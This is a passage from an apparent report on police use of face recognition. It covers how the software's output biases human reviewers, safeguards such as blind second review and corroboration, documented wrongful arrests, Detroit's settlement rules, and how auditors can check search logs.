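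The makeup of the gallery affects reviewers as well as the software. People usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to match, but participants in the 2015 study did slightly better on non-white faces (52% correct) than on white faces (48%). White and colleagues think this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had far more white strangers to choose from and found closer lookalikes. They didn't design the study to test this. If they are right, human review could narrow or widen a gap between groups depending on who is in the gallery, so a force would have to measure the effect on its own lists.

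### Examiners, super-recognisers and training

Some people are reliably better at matching faces. Facial examiners are trained in forensic comparison and work through a face feature by feature, often taking far longer than an operator could. Super-recognisers are naturally exceptional at recognising and remembering faces, with or without training. The Australian university UNSW worked with NIST and others on the first study to compare both groups with algorithms (UNSW, 2018). Students had an error rate above 30%, while the professional groups had rates below 10%, according to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018). Nine of the 87 professionals got the maximum score.

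The advantage extends to harder images, such as masked faces. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, Noyes (2025) tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs with one person masked, and both groups outperformed the controls. On candidate lists, the examiners' advantage in 2015 came from choosing fewer wrong people. When the right person was on the list, examiners picked that person more often than everybody else did and a stranger less often, but wrongly answered "not there" equally often. A force that hires examiners can therefore expect fewer false leads and more correct ones.

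It isn't clear how much of this skill comes from training. In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, evidence given to the UK Parliament in 2021, White, Towler and colleagues described face recognition ability as a stable, largely genetic trait. They said some training methods help, but much less than choosing the right people, and that commercial courses are often ineffective even when trainees rate them highly. The best-supported technique for beginners is teaching them to compare particular features instead of the overall impression.

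A force that wants better reviewers could therefore start by testing the staff it has. A standard face-matching test takes little time, and the gap between 20% and 85% on the passport lists is larger than any gain researchers have found from training. The test should use candidates picked by the force's own software, so that it resembles the work.

Few users get even basic training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Findings about examiners provide very little evidence about searches like those.

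### How the software's answer sways the reviewer

Edakoth's volunteers judged each pair without knowing whether the software had matched it. A police reviewer nearly always knows that it has, because the candidate wouldn't be on the screen otherwise. Knowing this may lead the reviewer to give the software's answer more weight than it deserves, which researchers call automation bias.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect by labeling pairs of faces. They showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs and included 343 of the volunteers in the analysis. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people" and read that a computer, or another human, had made the decision. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels gave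 no information about whether the faces matched.

The researchers separated two things that could go wrong. A reviewer might become worse at telling true pairs from false ones, or might simply demand less resemblance before saying "same". If *H* is the share of true pairs accepted, *F* is the share of false pairs accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, then:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

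criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2

Higher sensitivity means better discrimination, and a higher criterion means more reluctance to say "same".

| Label on the pair | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label mainly shifted people's criterion, meaning how readily they called a pair a match. People shown "same" accepted more pairs, both matching and non-matching. Their ability to tell the two apart didn't change by more than chance could explain, though the study is too small to rule out a slight loss. It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. Reviewers were already looking at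 the faces, so telling them to look harder may not help much if the label shifts their criterion.

In an earlier experiment, Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people likewise followed the labels on the screen, even after the researchers told them not to. The machine's influence grows when the task is difficult or hurried, as it is for an officer with a blurred still and a suspect walking away. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger effect when the faces were masked. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people with less time relied on the machine more.

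Reviewers also overrule the software when it is right. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people a highly accurate system's answers and told them how accurate it was. Most people improved, but on average they remained much less accurate than the system alone. They often accepted its errors, even on pairs that most people find easy, and rejected many of its correct answers. Mueller and colleagues used an algorithm that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs. They told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, but none of the participants reached 100%.

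These results are a reasonable argument for removing the human from a passport gate with good lighting, where the software is far better than the person beside it. They are a weaker argument for removing the human from a police search, because laboratory images rarely include the poor stills on which the software makes most of its mistakes, and because a person can notice a tattoo or scar that the software does not use.

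The software's stated accuracy also affects whether people correct its errors. In January 2026, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, described one algorithm to the same participants as 95% accurate in one block of pairs and 70% accurate in another. It was about 93% accurate throughout. When people believed the lower figure, their odds of correcting one of its errors were about 1.4 times as high, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. A vendor's accuracy figure printed beside a candidate might therefore make an officer less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

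### Hiding the score, the rank and the criminal record

The simplest remedy is to hide the candidates' confidence scores and biographical details from the person comparing the faces. To test how much harm this information does, Stewart and Kukucka had 149 people compare real surveillance images of two suspects with three candidates per suspect. All the candidates were lookalikes found on the internet and presumably innocent. For one suspect, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. For the other, they randomly described one candidate as having a record of similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the crime, and one as having served in the Coast Guard.

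People thought the face with the top score looked most like the suspect, giving it an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But the scores had no effect on whom they finally chose. The criminal record did affect their choice, with 51% of those who picked somebody choosing the man with the record, about twice the share for either of the others. In the task with scores, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, compared with 57% in the task with biographies.

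The study doesn't show that scores are harmless. Most participants did badly on a check of whether they had taken in the details, which would weaken any effect. The faces with scores were also all white and the faces with biographies all Black, so the study can't separate the effect of the type of information from the difficulty of the faces. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which rank changed decisions about fingerprints. Researchers shuffled the search results, and professional examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match.

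Mueller and colleagues found that when the software gave only "match" or "mismatch", people drifted towards saying "match" and became overconfident on the pairs that were difficult for the algorithm. Showing a similarity score reduced both problems, because people could see when the software was near its threshold. But nine in ten pairs in the study were true matches, and the score was always on the right side of the threshold. On a candidate list, the highest-scoring stranger may have a high score only because the gallery is large.

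A practical safeguard is to hide the score and rank until the reviewer has recorded a decision, and to leave the criminal record out of the comparison entirely. Hiding the rank means shuffling the list, which has almost no drawback with eight faces. With 100, shuffling removes the reviewer's only guide to where to start, so the list should be shortened first.

### Judging before seeing the answer

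The evidence is mixed on whether letting people decide first stops the software from swaying them. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, February 2026) reports three experiments with an algorithm that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one, 80 people could ask for the algorithm's answer whenever they wanted. They asked about a quarter of the time, mostly followed the answer, and did no better overall than when it was on the screen from the start.

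In one test, 86 people judged whether pairs of faces matched, then saw the algorithm's answer only if it differed from theirs. They were right on 93.2% of pairs, which was very slightly better than the algorithm alone but not significantly better than when they saw its answer immediately.

The average hides a problem with the machine's mistakes. Out of every 100 pairs that the algorithm got wrong:

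- about 26 fooled the person in the same way, so the two agreed and nobody raised a warning
- about 62 ended correctly, because the person disagreed and stuck to the right answer
- about 12 ended wrongly, because the person was right and then switched

So about 38 of the 100 errors remained, compared with about 28 when people saw the answer from the start. The study contained only nine pairs that the algorithm got wrong, so these numbers could easily change. But the 26 are a reminder that agreement between a person and a machine isn't strong evidence when both find the same strangers alike, and a system that flags only disagreements will miss those cases.

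Recording a decision before seeing the score takes a few seconds and is still useful, because the case file will show any later change. If an operator writes "probably different", sees a score of 98% and changes the answer to "same", an auditor or defence lawyer can ask why.

### A second reviewer, and test cases slipped into the work

A second opinion is the traditional safeguard, and EU law requires one for some systems. In theory, if one untrained reviewer accepts 21% of false matches and a second makes independent mistakes at the same rate, both will accept only about 4%. But if each recognises 67% of true pairs, both will recognise only 45%, so requiring both to agree also rejects more true matches.

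The calculation overstates how many false matches a second reviewer would catch, because people tend to find the same pairs difficult. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, ratings from separate groups of participants had correlations of about 0.9. In the extreme case, where every reviewer accepts the same one in five false matches and rejects the rest, a second reviewer catches none that the first missed. The true benefit lies somewhere between zero and the calculated figure, and a force could measure it by giving both reviewers pairs whose answers it already knows.

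The second reviewer also must not know what the first one decided. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were told an imaginary super-recogniser's decision before making their own. It biased their decisions towards the same answer, and the effect was just as strong in people who were good at recognising faces. The British arrangement does not meet this requirement, because the investigating officer who reviews what the operator has passed on knows that the operator thought it was a match.

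If a second reviewer receives only the candidates that the first accepted, the second knows the first's answer to every one, even when the first's name and notes are hidden. The queue has to include some rejected candidates, or pairs of photos known to show different people, in a random order.

White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to candidate lists to measure how often staff overlook them. A candidate list made up entirely of suspects has been called "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who can't have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened. Witness line-ups already include innocent fillers.

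Suppose each list contains ten real candidates and ten fillers who look equally like the probe. If an operator picks a filler in 30 of 1,000 searches, the operator has probably also picked the wrong person from the real candidates about 30 times, and nobody would otherwise have known about those errors. Fillers could also reduce the problem of rare mismatches by giving live reviewers more of them to find, though none of these studies tested that on police staff. The main difficulties are finding photographs that are similar enough and making sure that no officer visits a filler's family.

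### Averaging people and machines

Averaging has the strongest laboratory evidence, and the reviewers don't need to confer. Each one rates the pair separately, say from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), and a computer averages the ratings. If three people give a pair +2, −1 and −2, the average is about −0.3 and the pair is rejected, although the first reviewer alone would have accepted it. To include an algorithm, an analyst rescales its score to the same range, using pairs already known to match or differ, and averages it with the reviewers' ratings.

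In the 2018 study, averaging several people's answers made their performance more accurate and more predictable. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) reports that combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy on the test, better than either alone. Some professionals had already got the maximum score unaided, so this result doesn't show that the combination would be perfect in general. Discussion seems to work less well than averaging. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs of people who worked together did no better than the better of the two, and no better than expected if their errors were independent.

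Averaging works only if the judgements are independent, so the reviewer should judge the faces before seeing the algorithm's score. It also works less well on a candidate list than on a pair somebody else chose. The algorithm selected every face on the list for its high score, so adding that score to the average gives the reviewer little new information. A second algorithm from another vendor might add more, because different products can disagree about the same pair, but it would have to run on the same photographs, so any problem caused by a bad photograph would affect both algorithms.

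The time needed for extra reviewers depends almost entirely on when they are brought in. Edakoth's volunteers took up to about 50 seconds a pair. At that pace, one person checking 20 candidates for each of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches on the Police National Database would need about 7,000 hours a month, and three people would need about 21,000 in total. If reviewers check only the face an operator has already picked, each additional reviewer needs at most about 350 hours a month for the whole country. Those reviewers can't recover a true match that the operator overlooked, but they can catch a false one before an officer acts on it. Given how little time this takes, it is hard to justify relying on one person's judgment.

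## Corroborating a match before acting on it

Because several reviewers can all accept the same lookalike, police policies commonly treat a match as a lead, a reason to look into someone, and not as evidence that the person committed the crime. Jacksonville Beach, Florida, has had such a policy since April 2022, describing results as "strictly investigative leads". Its police still obtained a warrant in August 2024 to arrest Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been there. The policy didn't list anything that an officer had to check first, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in the American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit on Dillon's behalf.

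### What counts as corroboration

Corroboration is evidence of identity that doesn't depend on how alike the faces look. An officer can test a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the matched person were an innocent lookalike. The person's fingerprint on the till is stronger corroboration than a witness's identification, because a lookalike is very unlikely to have left the print but quite likely to be mistaken for the culprit.

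- Location records, such as phone data, licence plate readers and card payments, can put someone near the crime or far from it.
- A physical description covers things the software doesn't compare, such as height, build and tattoos. It is much better at ruling people out than at confirming them, because a man of 6ft 2in can't be a thief of 5ft 6in, but a great many men are 5ft 6in.
- Physical evidence, such as DNA, fingerprints or stolen goods, can do both.
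- An alibi check means asking the person where they were, then looking for records that confirm or contradict the answer.

These checks are useful only if police wait for the results. According to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 before they had DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Parks spent ten days in jail.

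Officers also need to know where each piece of evidence came from. Yu and Wessler describe a bank fraud in Maryland in which the bank's investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. One search by an unknown person had come to look like both an identification and an earlier investigation, and Williams spent six months in jail because of it.

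If a gallery holds five photographs of a man and only one of them ranks near the top of the search results, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery at all. This can justify dropping him as a candidate. But even if all five rank near the top, that doesn't corroborate the match, since a good lookalike may resemble the culprit in every picture.

### Why a line-up mostly repeats the match

In an American photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among at least five innocent fillers. If police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect would resemble the culprit only by luck, so a witness who picks him adds evidence of his guilt. If they found him by searching millions of faces, he will resemble the culprit even if he is innocent, so the witness's choice adds less. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), a lawyer for Robert Williams,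 whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, called the result "a rigged lineup". Dillon's complaint adds that police often choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers look less like the culprit than he does.

In July 2026, researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology published *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, an experiment on whether larger galleries make this worse. They used police booking photographs of Black men and chose eight of the men to play culprits. For each culprit, they searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs, excluding any of the man himself, and took the most similar face. They put that lookalike in a line-up with five fillers, and the culprit in another line-up with the same fillers.

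The 104 participants learned each culprit's face by sorting eight photographs until they had separated the four that showed him. After a minute's break, they saw the six faces in the line-up one at a time and said whether each was the man they remembered.

| Line-up contained | Picked the culprit or lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
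| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the smallest gallery, people were about 6.7 times as likely to pick the suspect when he was the culprit as when he was a lookalike. With the largest, they were only 2.7 times as likely. An identification with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 is very weak evidence, though juries tend to find identifications persuasive.

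The increase at 24,000 photographs is unlikely to be chance, but it rests on only six lookalikes, so one or two striking resemblances could account for much of it. Enlarging the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photographs made almost no difference. Filler picks also rose with the largest gallery, though not significantly, and closer lookalikes don't explain that. Two of the culprits in that condition were new and may have been harder to remember.

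The paper also concludes that larger galleries make people more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the rise between galleries of 5,000 and 24,000 was significant, and the averages include people who picked fillers.

Police galleries are far larger than any in the experiment, so they probably contain closer lookalikes. Real witnesses also rarely get several minutes to study a culprit's face. The ratio in a real case could be quite different from 2.7, but it's hard to see why it would be much higher.

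Under Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology*, police who identify a suspect through face recognition may not hold a line-up unless other evidence also supports the suspicion. The rule took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). It prevents a line-up from being the only corroboration, but it doesn't make the witness's choice independent of the match, because an innocent suspect with some other weak evidence against him may still look like the culprit.

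### Where five arrests went wrong

Robert Williams's case went wrong when an examiner chose his old driving licence photograph, ranked ninth of 243 candidates. The Michigan State Police had found the candidates by searching about 49 million photographs for the man on security video of a 2018 theft from a Shinola watch shop. A witness then picked Williams from a line-up. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. His lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

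In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face recognition search returned an old booking photograph of her. Police had put an old driving licence photograph of her in a line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was arrested, but the victim's description didn't mention a pregnancy, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the woman in the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant. An officer could have cleared Woodruff by looking at her, but police held her for 11 hours. She sued, and lost in 2025.

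Comparing heights would have cleared Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 after a witness picked him from a line-up. "The guy they were looking for was [5-foot-6], and I'm 6-2," he told CBS, as quoted in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. He was also about 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

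In Dillon's case, the police did look for other evidence. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. An officer circulated pictures of the man, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate force, ran a face search and replied with Dillon's name. Based on the complaint, the table compares what the officer had learned with what the warrant application contained. No court has yet tested these allegations.

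| What the officer had learned | What the judge read |
|---|---|
| The pictures searched were apparently phone photographs of a screen, with the face turned and partly in shadow | "a 93% match on facial features" |
| The restaurant manager called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon lived over 300 miles away | Neither fact |
| Plate readers had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days | Nothing |
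| Dillon denied it by phone and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Nothing |
| The manager, who picked Dillon from a line-up two months later, had been busy and hadn't heard everything the man said | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |

The plate search is weaker evidence than the complaint suggests, because cameras miss cars and a suspect can travel in someone else's. The "regular customer" remark is much stronger evidence, and it also suggested an easy next step. The complaint alleges that nobody looked for images from the man's earlier visits, which might have been sharper, or for a mobile order, which might have given the police his name.

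The sheriff's office has been involved in other mistaken arrests. Its officers had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina for a car theft, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He had spent nearly three months in jail according to the complaint, or more than 50 days according to *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (Action News Jax, 2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports on another innocent man, who also lost $45,000.

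In Fargo, North Dakota, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from other people's accounts. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the suspects' fake cards through their own face recognition software, which led them to Angela Lipps in Tennessee (Ratanpal, 2026). Even a correct match would have identified only the person in the card's photograph, who may not have been the person who carried it into the bank.

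Fargo's investigators wrongly assumed that the state intelligence centre had also searched their surveillance photographs, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). A detective wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. She spent more than five months in custody before her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee, according to The Blaze.

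The police chief apologised in March 2026. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that searches must now go through unit commanders and that only state or federal bodies may run them. But a search by a state centre could also have returned Lipps. A rule requiring someone to find out where the suspect was on the day of the crime would have done more to protect her.

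### Why nobody knows how many there are

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States have risen quickly. Wessler's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* gave at least seven in April 2024. The Federation of American Scientists gave at least nine as of March 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 that April, and Dillon's complaint gave 15 in July. Most of the 14 arrests were already public in March, so the increase from nine to 14 mostly reflects differences in which arrests each list included.

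All these figures are minimums. Legal Aid, which defends people in New York who can't afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven such arrests in five years, while the ACLU's national list includes only one from the city. Cases can also take years to become known. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026.

Many defendants may never learn that police used the software, and those who don't know about the search can't report that it was wrong. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*.

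### Is the software to blame, or the police?

Police can point to many arrests that nobody has shown to be mistaken. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. An arrest doesn't prove that the police solved the crime, and they might have found some of these people without face recognition. Still, at least one of those searches probably identified somebody the police would otherwise have missed.

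Defenders of face recognition blame wrongful arrests on bad police work. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* makes this argument, citing another Washington Post investigation. Of 23 police departments with detailed enough records, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This figure counts departments rather than arrests, and covers only departments that shared their records, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does show that the practice isn't confined to a few careless departments.

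The cases support much of this argument. Woodruff's pregnancy, Trevis Williams's height, Dillon's home and scar, and Lipps's bank records could each have stopped an arrest without any improvement in the software.

The police in Jacksonville Beach would not have suspected a crab fisherman from Fort Myers if a face search hadn't returned him. In an ordinary investigation, most suspects have some connection to the place, the victim or the stolen goods. A search of millions of photographs can return people with no such connection, so police who skip the usual checks are more likely to arrest an innocent person.

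The software also makes some of the usual checks, such as witness line-ups, less reliable. The complaint says that in more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. Wessler argues that a warning to investigate further isn't enough, because the extra steps can compound the error. Better policing would prevent most of these arrests, but it has to include different checks from the ones officers are used to.

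### The Detroit rules

Robert Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes them in full. The main ones are:

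- Officers may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and home invasions, and only with still images. Shoplifting, the crime for which they arrested Williams, no longer qualifies.
- The unit that runs searches must refuse unsuitable pictures. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on any lead.
- A report on the lead must go with any warrant request. It shows the original picture and any edits, and lists the flaws that could make the result unreliable. It also gives the number of other photographs of the same person in the database.
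- Officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the basis of a match alone, or a match plus a line-up. They need "additional independent reliable evidence".
- Before a line-up, a supervisor must confirm that there is independent evidence against the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who shows the pictures must not know which one is the suspect.
- Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

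The requirement for independent evidence provides most of the protection against acting on a wrong match. Another rule bans pictures "derived from facial recognition" from line-ups, but police could comply by using a different photograph of the same person, as they did with Woodruff. The form on which officers record their further evidence has a box for "Witness Statements", and a supervisor would have to make sure that officers don't tick it when a witness merely thought the face looked right.

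It is hard to tell how well the rules work. The ACLU's list has three Detroit arrests between July 2019 and February 2023, and none from then until April 2026. At the earlier pace, there would have been two or three more. But some cases take years to become public, and with numbers this small the drop could easily be chance. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* also reports that Detroit had already changed its policies after Woodruff's arrest, so any improvement may have begun before the settlement.

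The settlement also required the police to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that had no independent support. An audit like this can find wrongful arrests that nobody has complained about. Repeating it on cases since 2024 would show whether officers follow the new rules.

### A worked decision

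Suppose a man robs a petrol station at 9.40 one evening. In the best camera image, his face is turned away and half in shadow. Police search five million photographs with no minimum similarity score. The operator and a second reviewer, working separately, both choose the second-ranked candidate, who lives 60 miles away.

The police need a starting estimate of how likely he is to be the robber, and the similarity score can't provide one. Suppose the force has followed up earlier searches that used equally poor pictures, and found that one in five candidates who reached this stage was the right person. The odds that he is the robber are then 1 to 4. The table shows how one further piece of evidence would change those odds. The line-up percentages come from the Notre Dame experiment, and the others are invented for illustration.

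| Further evidence | Likely if he is the robber | Likely if he is a lookalike | Likelihood ratio | Chance he is the robber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 20% |
| The cashier picks him from a line-up | 55% | 20% | 2.7 | 40% |
| His phone was near the petrol station at 9.40 | 80% | 0.2% | 400 | 99% |
| His phone was at home, 60 miles away | 10% | 95% | 0.1 | 3% |

After the line-up, he is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. The phone record is much more informative, but only because he lives so far away. If he lived next door to the petrol station, his phone might be there half the time even if he were innocent. The ratio would fall from 400 to 1.6, and the chance that he is the robber would be only 29%.

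The officer should start with the quickest checks that could rule out the matched man. Police records may show that he was in prison that night, or that he is much taller than the man who walked past the height marks on the shop door. Either fact would rule out an arrest unless the record was wrong. Next, the officer could ask him where he was and check the answer against his work rota or card payments. A good alibi would also rule out an arrest.

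If those checks don't rule the man out, the officer can seek his phone records and compare his fingerprints with any on the counter. The officer could arrest him if his phone was near the scene and the officer had confirmed that he was carrying it, or if his fingerprint was in a place that customers don't touch. The warrant application should include the poor picture, his rank on the list and any evidence in his favour.

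If the records are missing and there are no fingerprints, the chance is still about one in five. A line-up would then add too little to justify an arrest. The officer should record him as an unresolved lead and go back to the petrol station to look for a better picture.

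## Auditing use from logs, case files and published figures

Auditors can check how police use face recognition by examining the records of many searches, which can show whether staff followed the rules and what happened to the people they matched. Useful records include leads marked as unresolved and notes of what an officer checked before an arrest. Auditors don't need access to the software or test photographs for this work, but they depend on what the police wrote down and are willing to hand over.

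### The record a search should leave

| Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Who ran the search, who asked for it, and when | Whether both had the training and authority |
| The reason and the case number | Whether the crime was one that the rules allow |
| The original probe and every edited copy | Whether the edits could have produced the match |
| The gallery, software version, threshold and list length | Which test results apply to the search |
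| All candidates, with scores and ranks | Whom the operator rejected, and whether a better candidate was there |
| Each reviewer's decision, with the time | Whether the reviews took place, and in what order |
| Other evidence of identity, with the date police obtained it | Whether it came before the arrest or after |
| The outcome, including releases and dropped charges | Whether the match was right |

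The system can write most of these entries automatically. Staff have to supply the reason, the other evidence and the outcome, so those are the most likely to be missing.

Auditors can easily overlook edits to the probe image. In 2022, New York's inspector general for the police couldn't audit the department's searches, partly because staff altered the submitted images before searching, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. An auditor who has only the submitted image can't tell whether the operator brightened it slightly or redrew half the face. Keeping both the submitted image and the edited one solves this, as long as the log also holds a hash of each file, which would no longer match if anybody changed the file later.

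The force should save the candidate list too, because the auditor may not be able to recreate it. Police add and delete photographs all the time, and a software update can change every score. However, saving the list also keeps a record of innocent people who happened to look like a suspect. A force could limit this by storing reference numbers and scores for most candidates, and photographs only for those the operator passed on.

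Logs also need to include searches that find nobody. If an operator tries six versions of a picture and only the sixth returns a plausible match, the five failed searches are part of the evidence about that match.

### Choosing which cases to read

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to find out whether the log is complete. The auditor can compare its total with the number of searches on the supplier's server, or take arrest files that mention face recognition and look for the matching entries in the log. The auditor should also ask detectives whether they ever send pictures to other units or agencies, because those searches will be in somebody else's log, if they were logged at all.

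Suppose a police force ran 12,000 searches last year. Of these, 11,000 produced no lead, 900 produced a lead but no arrest, and 100 led to an arrest. A random sample of 400 would contain only about three arrests, which are the cases where a mistake does most harm. It is better to read all 100 arrest files and draw 150 searches at random from each of the other two groups. The auditor should make the draw after the year has ended, so that nobody at the force can choose the files or tidy them up.

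The results then need weighting. Suppose the auditor looks for searches that lacked a supervisor's review.

| Group | Searches | Files read | No review | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Lead, no arrest | 900 | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| No lead | 11,000 | 150 | 60 | 4,400 |

A quarter of the files in the sample had no review, but across all 12,000 searches an estimated 4,590, or about 38%, had none. The most useful figure covers only the 1,000 searches that produced a lead, of which 190 (19%) had no review. Each of those 190 could have put a stranger under suspicion, while skipping the review of a search that found nobody does little harm. An audit that publishes a single percentage should state which searches it covers.

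Even if all 150 sampled files on leads contained a supervisor's review, as many as 16 of the 900 files could lack one, at 95% confidence.

Missing files are harder to deal with. Suppose 80 of the 100 arrest files contain independent evidence, 8 don't, and nobody can find the other 12. The share of arrests without such evidence is then between 8% and 20%. Leaving out the missing files would give 9%, but that assumes lost files are no worse than the rest, which seems optimistic.

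### Following a case from search to arrest

The best source of rules for an auditor to judge each case against is usually the force's own documents. The Metropolitan Police, for instance, has an assessment of how its retrospective searches use personal data and why it considers them in the public interest. Using the force's own documents avoids an argument about what the rules ought to be.

The order of events matters as much as the list of documents. Here is an invented case.

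| When | Entry in the file | What the auditor notes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10.12 | Operator searches with the original CCTV still and passes on nobody | The first search failed |
| 3 March, 10.31 | Operator crops and brightens the still, searches again, and picks the candidate ranked seventh | The edits may have produced the match |
| 3 March, 10.33 | Supervisor approves | Two minutes is very little time |
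| 4 March | Witness picks the man from a line-up | A lookalike could pass this too |
| 5 March | Police arrest him | Police had no independent evidence |
| 9 March | Phone records put him 40 miles from the crime | Police could have waited for these |
| 20 March | Police release him, but the log still reads "suspect identified" | The force counts a mistake as a success |

An auditor who checked only whether a supervisor had approved the match and whether the file contained other evidence would pass this case. Reading the file and checking the dates takes longer, perhaps an hour or two, but it is the only way to see that on 5 March the police had no evidence except a resemblance.

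Two auditors should read some of the same files separately, because what counts as "independent evidence" is a matter of judgement. If one accepts a line-up and the other doesn't, they need a clearer definition before they publish a percentage.

### What logs can't show

A log doesn't show mistakes that nobody noticed. If the culprit's photograph was in the gallery and the operator overlooked it, the entry looks the same as one for a culprit whom the police had never photographed. False matches can also go unnoticed. If an operator passes on a name and the investigator, busy or unconvinced, does nothing, nobody finds out whether the name was right. It would be wrong to count that lead as either a success or an error.

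A Scottish review of retrospective searches found that almost 98% produced no lead. This figure doesn't show whether the software was at fault. Many of the people may never have been in the gallery, the pictures may have been too poor to match, or operators may have been rightly strict about what they passed on. A force that accepted every plausible face could easily report a much lower figure, but it would send officers to many more innocent people.

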